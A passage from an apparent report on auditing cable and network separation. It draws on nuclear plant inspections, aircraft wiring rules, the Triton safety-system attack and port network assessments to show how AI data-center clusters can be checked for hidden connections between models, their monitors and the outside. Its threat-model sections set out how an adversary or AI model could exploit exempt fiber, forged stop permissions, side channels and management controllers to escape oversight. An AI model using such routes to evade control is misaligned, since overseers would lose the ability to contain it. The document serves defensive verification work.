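Optical fiber raises the same problem on a larger scale. WNP-2 had a computer outside the safety class that collected readings, mostly from safety systems. Each signal traveled through safety-class wiring to an isolation device, then through ordinary wiring to a unit that combined the signals and sent them to the computer over fiber. The plant's criteria let installers run this fiber through any raceway, regardless of the separation rules, because fiber can't carry a fault current. This exemption is sensible for fire safety, but in an AI data center it would cover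 most of the cables that can carry commands.

#### Associated circuits

The NRC calls an ordinary circuit an associated circuit if it is connected to a safety circuit, or too close to one, without sufficient separation or isolation. It requires the plant to treat associated circuits with special care. The WNP-2 plant distinguished between circuits that draw power from a safety source and circuits that only share a raceway with safety cables or run within 6 inches of them inside a cabinet without a barrier.

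An ordinary cable can link two safety divisions that never come near each other. If it runs through a Division 1 tray, crosses the building, and then runs through a Division 2 tray, a fault or fire could travel along it from one division to the other, even though an inspector would measure an adequate gap between the divisions everywhere. The WNP-2 plant called this direct bridging and prohibited it. Its computerized cable list carried a warning note on any ordinary cable whose route could create such a bridge.

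The plant did allow a weaker form, in which two ordinary cables share an ordinary raceway after each has run beside a different safety division. A fault would then have to jump between cables twice more to reach the other division.

Artifactory, the package service in OpenAI's July incident, was a similar bridge, because each of its links was legitimate on its own.

Two clauses of IEEE 384-1992 contradict each other about whether an ordinary circuit that runs too close to a safety circuit can go without the "associated" label if an analysis shows it to be harmless. The NRC decided that the circuit must keep the label. This keeps it on the list that inspectors check, so they know it needs attention if someone later reroutes it.

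#### Colors, tags and numbers

WNP-2 had seven Class 1E divisions, each with its own color-coded markers. In general plant areas, installers marked each safety cable in a tray every 15 feet and at both ends. They marked the raceways every 15 feet too, as well as at both ends, at boxes used for pulling cable, and wherever the raceway met a wall. In the floor ducts under the control room, the interval was 5 feet. Ordinary cables in open trays needed a color marker only about every 100 feet, at their ends, and wherever they entered or left a raceway.

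The strictest rule applied to cabinets. If a safety cable from one division had to enter another division's cabinet, it was called an "intruder," and installers marked it about every 12 inches so that an inspector who opened the door could see at once which wires came from another division. Each cable also had a number that encoded its division and the equipment where it started, so inspectors could look it up in the cable list.

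A cable's color identifies its assigned division, but inspectors have to test or trace the cable to confirm where it goes. Safety cables needed no markers along their length inside a conduit, so inspectors had to rely on the tag outside and on installation records. When the plant upgraded an installed cable to Class 1E, staff first looked for records showing that it ran in the right raceways and met the installation requirements. If they could not find them, they had to test the cable electrically, reinspect its route and connections, and write new documentation.

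### The audit, from design to repair

The NRC's newest instructions for checking the separation and labeling of safety circuits took effect on April 1, 2026, and apply to the construction of advanced reactors. *Electrical Systems, Components, and Cables* (2026) covers power equipment and cables, and a companion procedure covers instrumentation. The owner and its contractors do most of the checking, and NRC inspectors check samples of the work and of the owner's checks.

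To review the design, inspectors start with the safety analysis report, in which the owner explains to the NRC how the plant will meet the rules. They check that engineers have correctly carried its requirements into the specifications, construction procedures and drawings. Any change made on site needs the same level of approval as the original design. Inspectors also check that the software that plans cable routes suits the job and that the owner controls who may override it, since an override could allow a route the software would reject.

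Builders and inspectors both need rules that they can apply on site. The WNP-2 criteria were written for engineers, designers, contractors, quality staff and operators, partly to make field checks simpler. "Physically separate" is hard to verify on its own, but two people can check "3 feet apart, with a marker every 15 feet" and get the same answer.

**Checks during installation.** The owner's quality staff should inspect each step before the next one covers it up, because walls, floors and panels will hide much of the work. Installation can also cause damage. Pulling a new cable through an occupied conduit can cut the cables already inside, and fiber is especially sensitive.

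Electricians then check each wire from end to end, a test called a ring-out. They confirm that the wire is unbroken and connects to the right point at both ends, and that the device draws power from the correct division. For fiber, they measure how much light gets through.

A ring-out tests only the connections that someone has listed, so an extra wire between divisions could pass unnoticed. Testing whole divisions is better for finding such wires. Builders send signals into one division at a time to confirm that each division's equipment is wired separately. Regulatory Guide 1.41, which the NRC lists as a reference for its inspectors, covers a similar test for emergency power. Staff power one group of equipment while the others are disconnected, and check that the others stay unpowered. If any come on, the groups are connected, even if no drawing shows it.

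Installation records should name the worker who did each job and the independent reviewer who verified it, with a space to sign off each step. Inspectors also check that these people had suitable training and that their test instruments were calibrated and traceable. If a fault turns up years later, the owner can use these records to find other work done by the same person or with the same instrument.

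In a walkdown, inspectors compare a sample of the installed equipment with the approved design drawings. For raceways, they check the type, the supports, the distance to neighboring raceways, and the position measured from the building's columns, floor or ceiling. For instruments, they check the labels, the segregation, and that the firmware version matches the design documents. *Electrical and I&C Codes and Inspection*, a set of training slides for NRC inspectors by Numark Associates, outlines a related standard, IEEE 336, which adds inspections of temporary conditions. These inspections would presumably turn up forgotten cables.

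In a vertical slice, inspectors can follow one system from design through purchasing and installation to testing, instead of checking one kind of work across the whole plant. This exposes errors that occur when one group hands work over to another. For example, an installer may follow a drawing perfectly, but the drawing may not match the specification, even if the specification is correct. The NRC's 2026 procedures use the vertical slice to check whether the owner, manufacturer or vendor is carrying out its quality assurance program.

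When someone finds a fault, the plant's owner must record, evaluate and fix it, and report it to the NRC if it is serious enough. Inspectors check this process as well as the faults, because a plant whose owner records faults without fixing them may be in worse condition than its records suggest.

Inspectors do not have to complete every step at every plant. They choose components partly by their importance to safety, and each project has its own plan for how many to sample. The statistical confidence a sample justifies depends heavily on whether anyone is hiding faults.

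### What inspectors found in the 1980s

In January and February 1983, an NRC team inspected Comanche Peak, a plant under construction in Texas, and found several areas where Class 1E raceways and cables did not meet the separation criteria. Some were too close to a redundant division or to pipes and other mechanical equipment, and others were not properly separated inside control panels. The NRC's *Licensee Programs for Inspection of Electrical Raceway and Cable Installations* (1985) gives no count, but attributes the problems partly to the owner's decision not to inspect for separation until installation was essentially complete.

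The same notice describes separation faults at seven other plants, which NRC teams inspected in 1983 and 1984.

| Plant | NRC inspection | What had gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WNP-2 | May–June 1983 | Weak controls on fixing known defects after builders handed systems to the testing staff |
| Perry | August–September 1983 | Site inspectors did not follow procedures, and passed faulty raceways |
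| Nine Mile Point 2 | November 1983 | Poor inspections and procedures; inspectors passed faulty work |
| Waterford 3 | February–March 1984 | Site inspectors did not apply the written criteria |
| Seabrook | May 1984 | Site inspectors missed faults, mostly in cables and panels already handed over for startup |
| River Bend 1 | August 1984 | Site inspectors passed raceways and cables that were too close together |
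| Shearon Harris 1 | October 1984 | Design documents gave different distances from the safety report |

The WNP-2 result is the most instructive because the NRC team arrived only about two months after the plant approved the latest version of its detailed criteria. Most of the safety-class trays complied, but the team still found faults. Good written rules evidently help, but they do not ensure that people follow them or fix mistakes.

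Signed records were no more reliable. At Perry and Nine Mile Point, the records marked the separation as acceptable when it was not, so a verifier who read only the paperwork would have concluded that the inspected work complied. At Seabrook and River Bend, the NRC found faults in work that the site's own inspectors had already checked. Nothing in the notice suggests that anyone lied.

Shearon Harris had a different problem. The site's inspectors were using the wrong distances, so they could have measured every raceway perfectly and still missed the faults. Only comparing the design documents with the safety report, which a vertical slice includes, would have revealed the error.

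The notice describes only plants where NRC teams found faults, so it can't show how common such faults were across the industry. It is much stronger evidence that an owner's inspection program can fail in many ways.

### Vogtle Unit 3

The problem recurred almost four decades later at Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, one of the first US reactors built from scratch in decades. The NRC dates its main finding to January 25, 2021, when construction was far along. The agency began a special inspection on June 21 to learn why so much of the electrical raceway system needed repair.

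The construction trade publication ENR reported in *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* that Southern Nuclear, which was responsible for the Vogtle site, had not adequately separated safety cables from ordinary ones for the reactor coolant pumps and for equipment that shuts the reactor down.

The NRC grades findings by safety significance, from Green (very low) through White and Yellow to Red. It initially reported one Green finding and two apparent violations more serious than Green. In November 2021 it finalized those two as White, meaning low to moderate significance. One was for failing to identify and correct separation and structural faults promptly. The NRC wrote that Southern Nuclear had not properly implemented its corrective action program, which led to construction quality issues and extensive rework. The agency also increased its oversight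 of the plant.

Georgia Power (2022), the utility that was building the plant, pointed out that the site's own corrective action program had already recorded both violations before the special inspection began. This does little to weaken the NRC's finding, because the site had apparently recorded the defects but fallen behind on fixing them.

The NRC later issued a Green finding because the owner had no process for quality control staff to verify that repairs had dealt with every separation fault inside a panel.

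Walkdowns in late 2021 found more raceway in need of repair than the company had expected, and the target for finishing Unit 3 slipped three months, from the second to the third quarter of 2022, according to ENR's *Vogtle Nuke Project Delayed Again as Utility Co-Owners Resist Rising Costs*. COVID-19 cases at the site also affected progress, so the separation faults probably do not explain the whole delay, and their share of it is hard to isolate.

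The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, cited testimony from the state regulator's staff that workers had to recut or replace about 8% of the cable issued for construction, or roughly 500,000 feet (95 miles). If the percentage is right, about 1,200 miles of cable were issued in total, which gives a sense of how much a plant contains. The cost of the rework is a trade secret, and the group does not report that separation faults caused the rework, so the figure can't be used to estimate what those faults cost.

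The NRC said the faults posed no increased risk to the public during the repairs because the reactor held no fuel (Utility Dive, 2021). If left uncorrected, they would have kept the plant from operating within the regulations. The inspection therefore worked, but because it came late, the owner lost time and had to redo work.

### Checking early and checking late

Comanche Peak and Vogtle both show why late checking is expensive. Installers who misunderstand a rule in the first month will repeat the mistake until someone notices. By then, other equipment may block access to the faulty raceway, and moving one cable may mean moving its neighbors. Later work may also have hidden the fault, leaving inspectors with only the records to check.

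However, the owner of Comanche Peak may have had a reason to wait. Separation depends on everything nearby, so a raceway that passes inspection in March can fail in June if someone installs another one beside it. An owner needs early checks to catch repeated mistakes while they are cheap to fix, and a complete walkdown at the end to establish what is there. Seabrook and WNP-2 suggest also checking when one organization hands equipment to another, because each may assume that the other has dealt with the defects.

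### The threat the rules assume

The separation distances at WNP-2 were meant to stop a fire that starts inside one division from spreading to another. They explicitly excluded fires from outside, burst pipes and flying debris, which other rules cover. IEEE based the 1992 distances on tests of internal electrical faults. None of this work concerned a person, or an AI model, trying to defeat the separation.

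An intelligent adversary would look for exemptions in the separation and labeling rules. Fiber can go anywhere because it carries no fault current. Cables inside conduits need no markers. At WNP-2, ordinary raceways without power cables needed no separation from safety raceways. A data cable between two systems could therefore meet every distance rule and still carry an attacker's commands.

The records have the same weakness. A second signature catches honest mistakes, but the worker and the reviewer may have the same employer. Records at Perry and Nine Mile Point were wrong even though nobody had an evident reason to falsify them, and a dishonest owner could make records much less accurate. Government inspectors reduce this risk by measuring installed equipment themselves, but they measure only a sample.

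The shutdown circuits at WNP-2 were fail-safe, meaning that loss of power triggered a shutdown. If a fire cut the cable, the reactor would stop, so the plant could relax some of its separation rules for these circuits. But it kept them in grounded raceways that carried only fail-safe cables. Otherwise a live wire from another circuit could touch one of them, keep it powered, and prevent a shutdown. An attacker could deliberately cause this contact, which would happen in a fire only by bad luck. OpenAI's stop service halts a model that gets no permission to continue, so anyone who can forge that permission could similarly keep the model running.

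The NRC considers attackers, but its inspectors cover cyber security separately from the wiring and instruments. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) states that digital systems need data communication independence in addition to physical, functional and electrical independence, and that the hazards of connected systems can be harder to identify because the systems are complex. Under the draft, hardware that sends data in only one direction is one acceptable way to prevent unauthorized access.

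## Aircraft wiring and industrial shutdown systems

Most of the separation faults the NRC found at nuclear plants dated from construction. Aircraft show how decades of repairs and added equipment affect separation after that, and industrial plants are examples of what happens when an attacker finds the openings left by everyday work.

### Two accidents and an aging fleet

In 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in midair, killing all 230 people aboard. Vapor in a fuel tank had ignited, most likely because a wiring failure let a spark into it. Two years later, Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11, crashed into the Atlantic after a fire, killing 229. Investigators could not establish the exact cause, but they found copper that had melted and hardened again on a cable of the in-flight entertainment system, near the fire's probable origin.

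The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes both accidents in its *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems/Fuel Tank Safety* (2007), the rule that followed them. Experts who examined other old airliners found corroded wires, bad repairs, and wire bundles full of metal shavings, dust and fluids that could feed a fire. These conditions were common across the fleet. Regulators had examined aircraft systems closely before approving them, but had assumed the wires between the systems were fine if crews followed standard industry practice.

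Engineers had also paid too little attention to wires that seemed unimportant. They reasoned that an airplane can fly without its entertainment system, so a failure in that system could not endanger it. The FAA rejects this reasoning in its guidance on the new rules, *Certification of Electrical Wiring Interconnection Systems on Transport Category Airplanes* (2007), because a short circuit in any wire can damage whatever lies beside it.

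### The separation rule

*System separation*, section 25.1707 of Title 14 in the current Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires enough physical separation between aircraft wiring and everything around it that a wiring failure will not create a hazardous condition. Manufacturers can use distance or a barrier that protects equally well. Where an aircraft must have redundant systems, their wiring must be separate too. The FAA recommends separate bundles and connectors, so that one fault can't disable both channels of an automatic landing system.

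Unlike the WNP-2 criteria, the rule sets no distances. Aircraft designs vary too much for fixed distances, so each manufacturer chooses and justifies its own. In one of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer decides to keep a wire bundle 2 inches from some hydraulic lines and to clamp it every 10 inches. At one hot, damp, vibrating spot, a single broken clamp would create a hazard, so the manufacturer doubles the clamps there. Measuring the gap on a new airplane would not have revealed this problem.

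The FAA usually prefers to separate wires by distance rather than with barriers. Wires can chafe inside a conduit, and a barrier hides them from inspectors. Mechanics also remove barriers to do their work and sometimes forget to put them back.

Like the WNP-2 criteria, the rule guards against electrical faults and does not cover optical fiber, so a system could comply and still have a path for commands. Verifiers can learn more from how the aviation industry maintains the required separation throughout an aircraft's life.

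### Zonal analysis

Zonal analysis examines an aircraft by location, whereas many of the nuclear checks follow a circuit from end to end. An engineer divides the aircraft into zones, lists everything in each one, including wires, pipes, hot-air ducts and the mechanical cables that move the control surfaces, and asks what a single failure there could damage. The FAA wants engineers to assume that any wire carrying power will arc, however unlikely that is. They must include the wires of every system, even those that don't matter to safety.

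This can expose a problem that circuit tracing misses. Two circuits may each follow an approved route and still run through the same compartment, and an inspector who checks one drawing at a time might never notice. The cables at Browns Ferry had this weakness.

The 2007 rule requires a version of zonal analysis that concentrates on wiring, called the enhanced zonal analysis procedure. Manufacturers examine each zone for wires and for material likely to build up around them, then write inspection and maintenance tasks for the zone. Airlines must add these tasks to their regular maintenance programs, so the work continues after the one-time design review, and mechanics repeat it for as long as the airplane flies.

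### Labels and later modifications

Section 25.1711 requires manufacturers to label wiring by a consistent method that makes clear what each component is, what it does and what limits apply to it. For redundant systems, the label must also give the separation requirement, so a mechanic can tell without the drawings that a bundle must be kept away from others. Labels must be where maintenance, repair and alteration staff can readily see them, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

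The FAA's guidance calls for the wire maker's identification at least every 15 inches and routing information preferably every 18 inches or less. At WNP-2, the usual interval for safety cables in trays was 15 feet. Aircraft labels must stay legible for the life of the component without harming it. The FAA discourages stamping wires with hot type because insulation has become thinner since the 1940s and the stamp can cut into it.

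Labels are most valuable when somebody changes the aircraft. The company that installs new equipment is often not the one that built the airplane, and it must take the original labeling scheme into account. The FAA gives the example of an airplane whose green wires serve a flight-critical system and whose purple wires serve non-essential ones. If a modifier uses purple for a critical system, later mechanics may see purple and green wires running together, conclude that mixing them is acceptable, and create more separation faults.

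When people modifying an aircraft can't tell from labels and records what an existing wire bundle does, the FAA advises them to route new wires separately from it. Otherwise, they might unknowingly run power for the entertainment system alongside the wiring for automatic landing. A data center could adopt nearly the same rule by forbidding technicians to plug anything into a switch whose purpose nobody can establish.

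Manufacturers also have to put their separation requirements in the maintenance instructions. If wiring for electronic flight controls needs 2 inches of clearance, the instructions must include that figure, because mechanics often move wire bundles to reach other parts.

FAA officials warn that inspections can age wires by repeatedly moving, pulling and flexing them, so when two programs call for inspecting the same wire, manufacturers should keep only the more thorough inspection. The agency, which was justifying its own rule, estimated that the whole rule would cost $416 million over 25 years and bring $801 million in benefits, about $506 million from fewer disruptions to airline operations and the rest from safety. It rejected as too expensive a recommendation to require wiring training for everyone likely to come into contact with the wires, and only encourages airlines to provide it.

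### Shutdown systems in process plants

A refinery or chemical plant has an ordinary control system that adjusts its pumps, valves and heaters. It also has a safety instrumented system, which acts when the process becomes dangerous. Sensors feed a controller called a logic solver, and if the readings cross a limit, the logic solver closes valves or cuts power without waiting for a person. This system does much the same job as a nuclear plant's protection system.

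The international standard for industrial shutdown systems is IEC 61511. According to The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from an industry group, clause 11.2 of the standard requires owners to consider separating the shutdown system from the control system, from the sensors through the wiring and logic solver to the valves. The main reason is to prevent a failure in the control system from disabling the shutdown system too. Separation also lets staff change the control system, which they do far more often, without disturbing the shutdown system, and makes the shutdown system easier to assess and to protect from intruders.

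IEC 61511 also lets engineers credit the ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of 10 at most, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, and requires them to look for causes that could defeat several protections at once.

The standard allows some sharing, but an engineer who wants to combine control and safety must analyze how the combined equipment could fail. According to the textbook excerpt in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, this work usually ends in complete separation. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements, and in all of them engineers program the controllers from a computer called an engineering workstation.

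| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
| --- | --- |
| Air-gapped | Nothing; the suppliers often differ too |
| Interfaced | A data link between the controllers, typically a simple serial line |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the engineering workstation |
| Common | The controller itself |

By 2017 the association considered air gaps a legacy design. Integrated systems were spreading, while common ones were still rare.

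### Separate or integrated

The main argument for fully separating the control and shutdown systems is that it limits what an intruder can reach. If both use one network, an attacker who gets into the control system can attack the shutdown system directly, as the industrial security company Dragos explains in *TRISIS Malware* (2017). Using different suppliers and design teams also makes it less likely that the same mistake will appear in both systems.

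Supporters of integration reply that air gaps are less complete than they look. *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* (Control Engineering, 2019), by two product managers at the control-system vendor Emerson, points out that staff eventually have to take event records out of an air-gapped system and bring updates in, often on USB drives, which are hard to secure. Two separate systems also need two sets of defenses, with twice the upkeep and more chances to overlook something. The article argues that an interfaced design can have five or more entry points to guard, whereas the best integrated designs send all traffic through one.

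Some of these arguments also persuade people who are not selling a product. In *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, Jamal and Daniels, engineers at a Saudi refinery and at the oil company Saudi Aramco, agree about the USB drives. They add that operators of isolated systems must watch two sets of screens and that staff tend to neglect security on a system they believe nobody can reach.

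The argument about a single entry point is weaker. One entry point is easier to guard than five, but the shutdown system then depends entirely on it, and the Emerson paper contains no figures on how often either design fails.

Rockwell Automation's *Logix SIS* promotes a shared platform partly because it reduces the need for separate engineering teams. The 61508 Association, however, treats a shared team as a risk that calls for extra care, since the same people may make the same error in both systems. At least part of the saving therefore comes from giving up the safeguard that separate teams provide.

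Separate systems are also easier to verify. The 61508 Association calls separation self-evident in the air-gapped and interfaced designs and less so in integrated ones. An inspector can see that two systems have different cables and controllers, but has to examine settings if they share a network.

### The Triton attack

In 2017 attackers got into the shutdown system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Jamal worked there when he and Daniels wrote their article. The malware became known as Triton, after the plant's Triconex safety controllers, which Schneider Electric makes. E&E News reconstructed the events from interviews and unpublished documents.

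The first sign came in June, when a Triconex unit shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider's specialists tested it on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of August 4, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again, although the control room engineers could see nothing wrong. This time investigators found the malware, and the plant stayed down for more than a week.

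A chain of network connections was one of two conditions that had left the controllers open to change. A poorly configured firewall let the attackers into the company's office computers, and from there they reached the plant's operational networks. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the shutdown system was connected to the operations network, against best practice.

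The other was a physical key switch on each controller, which staff turned to "program" when they needed to alter its instructions and to "run" for normal operation, which blocked changes. The attackers compromised at least six controllers, but E&E News reports that they could overwrite only those left in program mode. This limit held even though the attackers were skilled. The security company FireEye linked them to a Russian state research institute, and Schneider found that they had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller.

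The shutdown system was no longer independent, but it did fail safely. It stopped the process when a check of its code failed, according to a US government document, *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The attackers apparently had not meant to trigger the shutdown. If their software had worked as intended, they could have secretly kept control of the plant's last automatic protection.

#### What an audit would have caught

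Keys left in the program position would have been the easiest fault to find, because an inspector only had to open the cabinets and look. Schneider recommends keeping the controllers in locked cabinets, never leaving them in program mode, connecting the programming computers only to the safety network, and displaying an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the program position. Dragos reproduces these recommendations, which are specific enough to serve as a checklist.

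A walkdown that followed the cables from the shutdown system should have found its link to the operations network. The plant's drawings alone might not have revealed it. Dragos writes that staff often connect safety controllers to the wider network to collect data, and that operators may not know about all the connections. Finding the firewall fault, however, would have required reviewing the firewall's rules or trying to get through it.

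A yearly audit could have missed the keys if it fell on a day when they were in the right position. These accounts don't establish why staff left them in program mode. The presenter of the podcast Darknet Diaries guesses that it was laziness, since the walk from the control room took ten minutes. If he is right, staff had a reason to leave the keys in program mode whenever they expected another change. The alarm that Schneider recommended deals with this better than an inspector, because it covers every day between inspections.

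Later tests support relying on physical switches. Tinnel and Lindqvist's *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report* (2021) examined sensors, valve controls and similar instruments used in shutdown systems. Hardware write-protect switches were the only fully effective way to prevent unauthorized changes to the instruments' settings, but only 33% of the sampled devices had one.

### How separation decays

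Ordinary work could have caused most of the weaknesses at Petro Rabigh and in the aging airliners. A mechanic takes off a barrier to reach a pipe, an installer runs a new wire through the nearest bundle, or an engineer connects a safety controller to the office network because managers want its data. Each job may seem reasonable to the person doing it, so the facility can lose its separation without anyone deciding to give it up. A certificate from opening day therefore becomes less informative with every repair, even if the owner is honest.

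Labels help during a repair, when no inspector is there. Change control adds a requirement that someone other than the person who wants a new connection approve it, and a record of when any temporary connection must be removed. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems* drew a similar lesson from Triton, arguing that simple change-management procedures, which typically cost very little, could prevent such attacks. That probably underestimates attackers this capable, but it fits the case of the six keys.

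Inspectors then have to return, partly to check whether people are following the change procedures. How often they return should depend on how much work has been done since the last visit. An airliner's wiring may go months without anyone touching it, unlike the cabling of a large AI cluster. The best time to inspect is soon after a job, when a barrier is most likely to have been left off and the person who removed it still remembers where it goes.

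## Inspecting an AI cluster for every connection

Inspectors should expect an owner's account of an AI cluster's connections to be incomplete, even if the owner is honest. Most of the evidence for this comes from power plants and ports, whose owners have relied on isolated networks for much longer than AI developers have.

### How often isolated networks turn out to be connected

In January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, infected the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The company's firewall blocked the kind of traffic the worm used, but the worm came in through a consultant's leased data line, which joined the corporate network behind the firewall. It then spread to the plant's own network, which was linked to the corporate one, and clogged it. Operators lost a display of key safety readings for almost five hours and the plant's process computer for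 more than six, according to an NRC notice (2003). The control and protection systems kept working.

The NRC had warned plants about such bypass lines 11 months earlier. Davis-Besse's IT staff handled the warning but didn't tell the engineers who looked after the plant's computers. After the infection, the plant required its network staff to document every external connection and put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

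Sean McGurk, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a US House subcommittee in May 2011 that his department had assessed hundreds of private-sector sites and had never found an operations network that was separate from the company's business network. The sites averaged 11 direct connections between the two networks, and the most extreme had up to 250. These figures include connections that the owners knew about and wanted, so they don't measure how often owners were mistaken about their connections.

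*Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment*, U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's report on 2024, gives a better measure of how often operators are wrong about isolation. The command's teams test the networks of ports, shipping companies and related businesses that ask for help. More than half of the partners with industrial control networks misunderstood how those networks were separated. They believed that the networks could not reach the internet, or that nobody could reach them from the office network, and testing usually proved them wrong. The sample was small, as only nine of that year's 24 assessments covered industrial equipment. The 2025 missions again found missing or faulty separation, this time around the software that runs port terminals (Sivesind, 2026, *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*).

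Separation does work in some cases. The Coast Guard describes a 2024 ransomware attack that compromised a shipping company's office network and ship servers, but the ships kept operating because their control equipment was properly separated.

None of this gives a rate for AI companies, which probably have better network engineers than a typical port. But the links that OpenAI overlooked in 2026, through Artifactory and name lookup, were much like the consultant's line, because someone had set up each one for a legitimate purpose.

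### Fixing the boundary and listing what may cross it

The owner first marks on floor plans and network diagrams which rooms, racks and systems lie inside the boundary, and the inspector looks for omissions. The four zones in the NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson make a good checklist, but the inspector has to add building power and cooling, which the draft leaves out.

| Zone | Connections to expect | Easy to overlook |
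| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | Links to storage, to the management network and to other halls or sites | An AI gateway that runs inside this zone to serve agents |
| Data storage | Outside data sets, transfers of finished models | Databases on the office network or in a rented cloud that a model consults while answering |
| Access | Users, administrators, bulk-transfer machines | Administrators who log in from elsewhere |
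| Management | Server controllers, job scheduler, logs, security staff | Name lookups that the service forwards to outside servers |
| Power and cooling | Supervision, electrical monitoring, building management | Suppliers' maintenance links to chillers and generators |

The inspector should choose where to draw the line based on the claim being checked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) treats the whole cluster as one unit and concentrates on its north-south uplink, the chokepoint between the hardware and its operator. A line there crosses few cables and suits the claim that nothing inside can reach the outside. It cannot verify that a model is unable to reach its monitor, because the two may sit on the same side. That requires a second, inner line between the model's machines and the systems that monitor or control them, which many more cables will cross.

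The owner then lists the connections that may cross each line. Each entry should give the two ports, the purpose, the person responsible, an expiry date if the link is temporary, and the other connections of the device at the far end. An inspector who read that last item for Artifactory would have seen its internet access. Davis-Besse is a reason to keep one list for all departments.

Owners are likely to write the list of approved connections by recording whatever already exists, including links made by accident. The inspector can guard against this by asking for the list before anyone surveys the wiring, and by asking what would break without each connection.

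### Comparing drawings, cable schedules and port maps

The cluster's drawings show what its designers intended. A cable schedule lists every cable, with its type and the port at each end. A port map comes from the running network, where most data center switches can report which device is on each port because neighboring devices regularly send each other their names.

Comparing these documents produces a list of mismatches, and each one is either a clerical error or a cable that someone needs to check. If the schedule lists 64 cables going into a switch but the port map shows 65 active ports, the inspector knows to open that switch's rack.

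Records that agree can still be wrong, because large operators may generate the drawings, the schedule and the switch settings from one database, and a mistake there appears in all of them. Port maps also omit devices that don't broadcast a name, such as a passive optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fiber into a second fiber. They can also be wrong about a hostile device, which can broadcast a false name. Inspectors should at least watch someone extract the port map from the switches, because an owner can edit an exported file.

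### Labeling, and inspecting during construction

Each cable needs a label at both ends with its number, the zones it joins and its entry on the permitted list. Each network's cables need their own color, so that a red management cable in a switch full of blue training cables stands out to anyone who opens the rack, including a technician about to plug it in by mistake. Devices also need labels showing the zone and the network for every port.

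Labels describe individual cables, but a connection often consists of several. A short cable may run from a server to a patch panel, a board of sockets where technicians join short cables to long ones. A trunk of many fibers runs from there to another panel across the building, and another short cable completes the connection. All three labels can be correct even if someone used the wrong socket and the connection leads to the wrong place, so the inspector has to check the panels as well as the cables.

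Some large clusters also contain optical circuit switches, which redirect light between fibers, typically with tiny moving mirrors. A command can change which machines a fiber connects without anyone moving a cable. An inspection should therefore treat everything plugged into such a switch as connected, and the owner should not plug systems from both sides of an isolation boundary into the same switch.

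During construction, inspectors can photograph each cable run before the builders cover it and test each fiber as the installers finish it. These checks miss the wiring inside the many racks that suppliers deliver already wired, so the inspector must either visit the factory or open a sample on arrival. Phased construction also limits the checks, because one hall is often training models while contractors fit out the next. Contractors bring temporary Wi-Fi, cellular routers and laptops, so an inspection at handover should look specifically for this equipment.

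### Tracing every cable that crosses the boundary

For this step the inspectors ignore the cable schedule. They walk the perimeter and list every opening in the walls, floor and ceiling, including those for power, water, fire alarms, cameras, telephones and door locks. Then they identify everything that passes through each opening and follow every cable to both ends. They record the results in a table that links each opening to its contents and each cable to an entry on the permitted list, and they report anything they cannot match as a finding.

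Inspectors can identify a fiber by shining light in at one end and looking for it at the other. An optical time-domain reflectometer sends pulses into a fiber and times the reflections, which gives the fiber's length and the position of any joints. If the drawing shows 80 meters and the instrument measures 140, the fiber probably takes a different route. The inspectors must also count the strands, since a cable with 144 fibers may have only 12 in use, and someone could connect the other 132 later.

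Artifactory shows why inspectors have to trace connections through each device until every path ends inside the boundary or at a listed exit. At Davis-Besse, a trace that stopped at the firewall would have missed the consultant's line.

An adversary can get around even a complete trace of the data cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, points out that data could bypass the monitored fibers and that a state might hide hardware well enough to fool a trained inspector. Finding such hardware requires methods other than a walkdown.

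### Counting the devices

According to guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, designing a defensible industrial network first requires an inventory of equipment. In an AI cluster, the inventory should cover every device that can send or receive data, including those inside other devices. A server contains a baseboard management controller and often a network card with its own processor. It may also have spare network ports, USB sockets or a built-in radio. Rack power strips, cooling units and cameras have network connections too.

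The Coast Guard's work on cargo cranes shows why inspectors should open equipment instead of relying on the purchase order. Its teams examined Chinese-made cranes in 11 missions and found "unexpected services", including security camera systems and cellular modems on the part of the crane that grips the container. These were upgrades that were either missing from the contract or included without the owner realizing it. In some missions the teams put sensors on the switch inside the crane, and in others only at the gateway to a network of several cranes. A sensor at the gateway would not record traffic that left through a modem on the crane.

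This step produces a device count for each rack, which inspectors can compare with purchase and delivery records. Scanning the network with software is much faster but finds only devices that are powered, connected and able to respond. A physical count can miss parts inside the machines, such as radios. Manufacturers' data sheets help because servers of the same model normally either all have a radio or all don't, and the inspector can open one machine of each model to confirm this.

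Where possible, the owner should remove spare ports and radios or physically block them. Disabling a port in the switch's settings protects against a careless technician, but anyone who takes over the switch can enable the port again.

### The management network

A baseboard management controller has its own processor, memory and network address. On most AI servers it also has its own network port, which is cabled to a small management switch in the rack. Those switches connect through larger ones to the management zone, where administrators work. A cluster of 10,000 servers therefore has about 10,000 extra connections that carry no training data. According to Guo and Tomlinson, storage machines also have these controllers.

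An administrator who uses the controller can see the server's screen, type commands, and start the machine from a disk image attached over the network, which the server treats like a USB drive. Access to the controller is therefore nearly as good as physical access to the server. Firmware changes can also survive a reinstalled operating system and even a replaced disk, as Guo and Tomlinson note, so wiping a compromised server may not remove the intruder.

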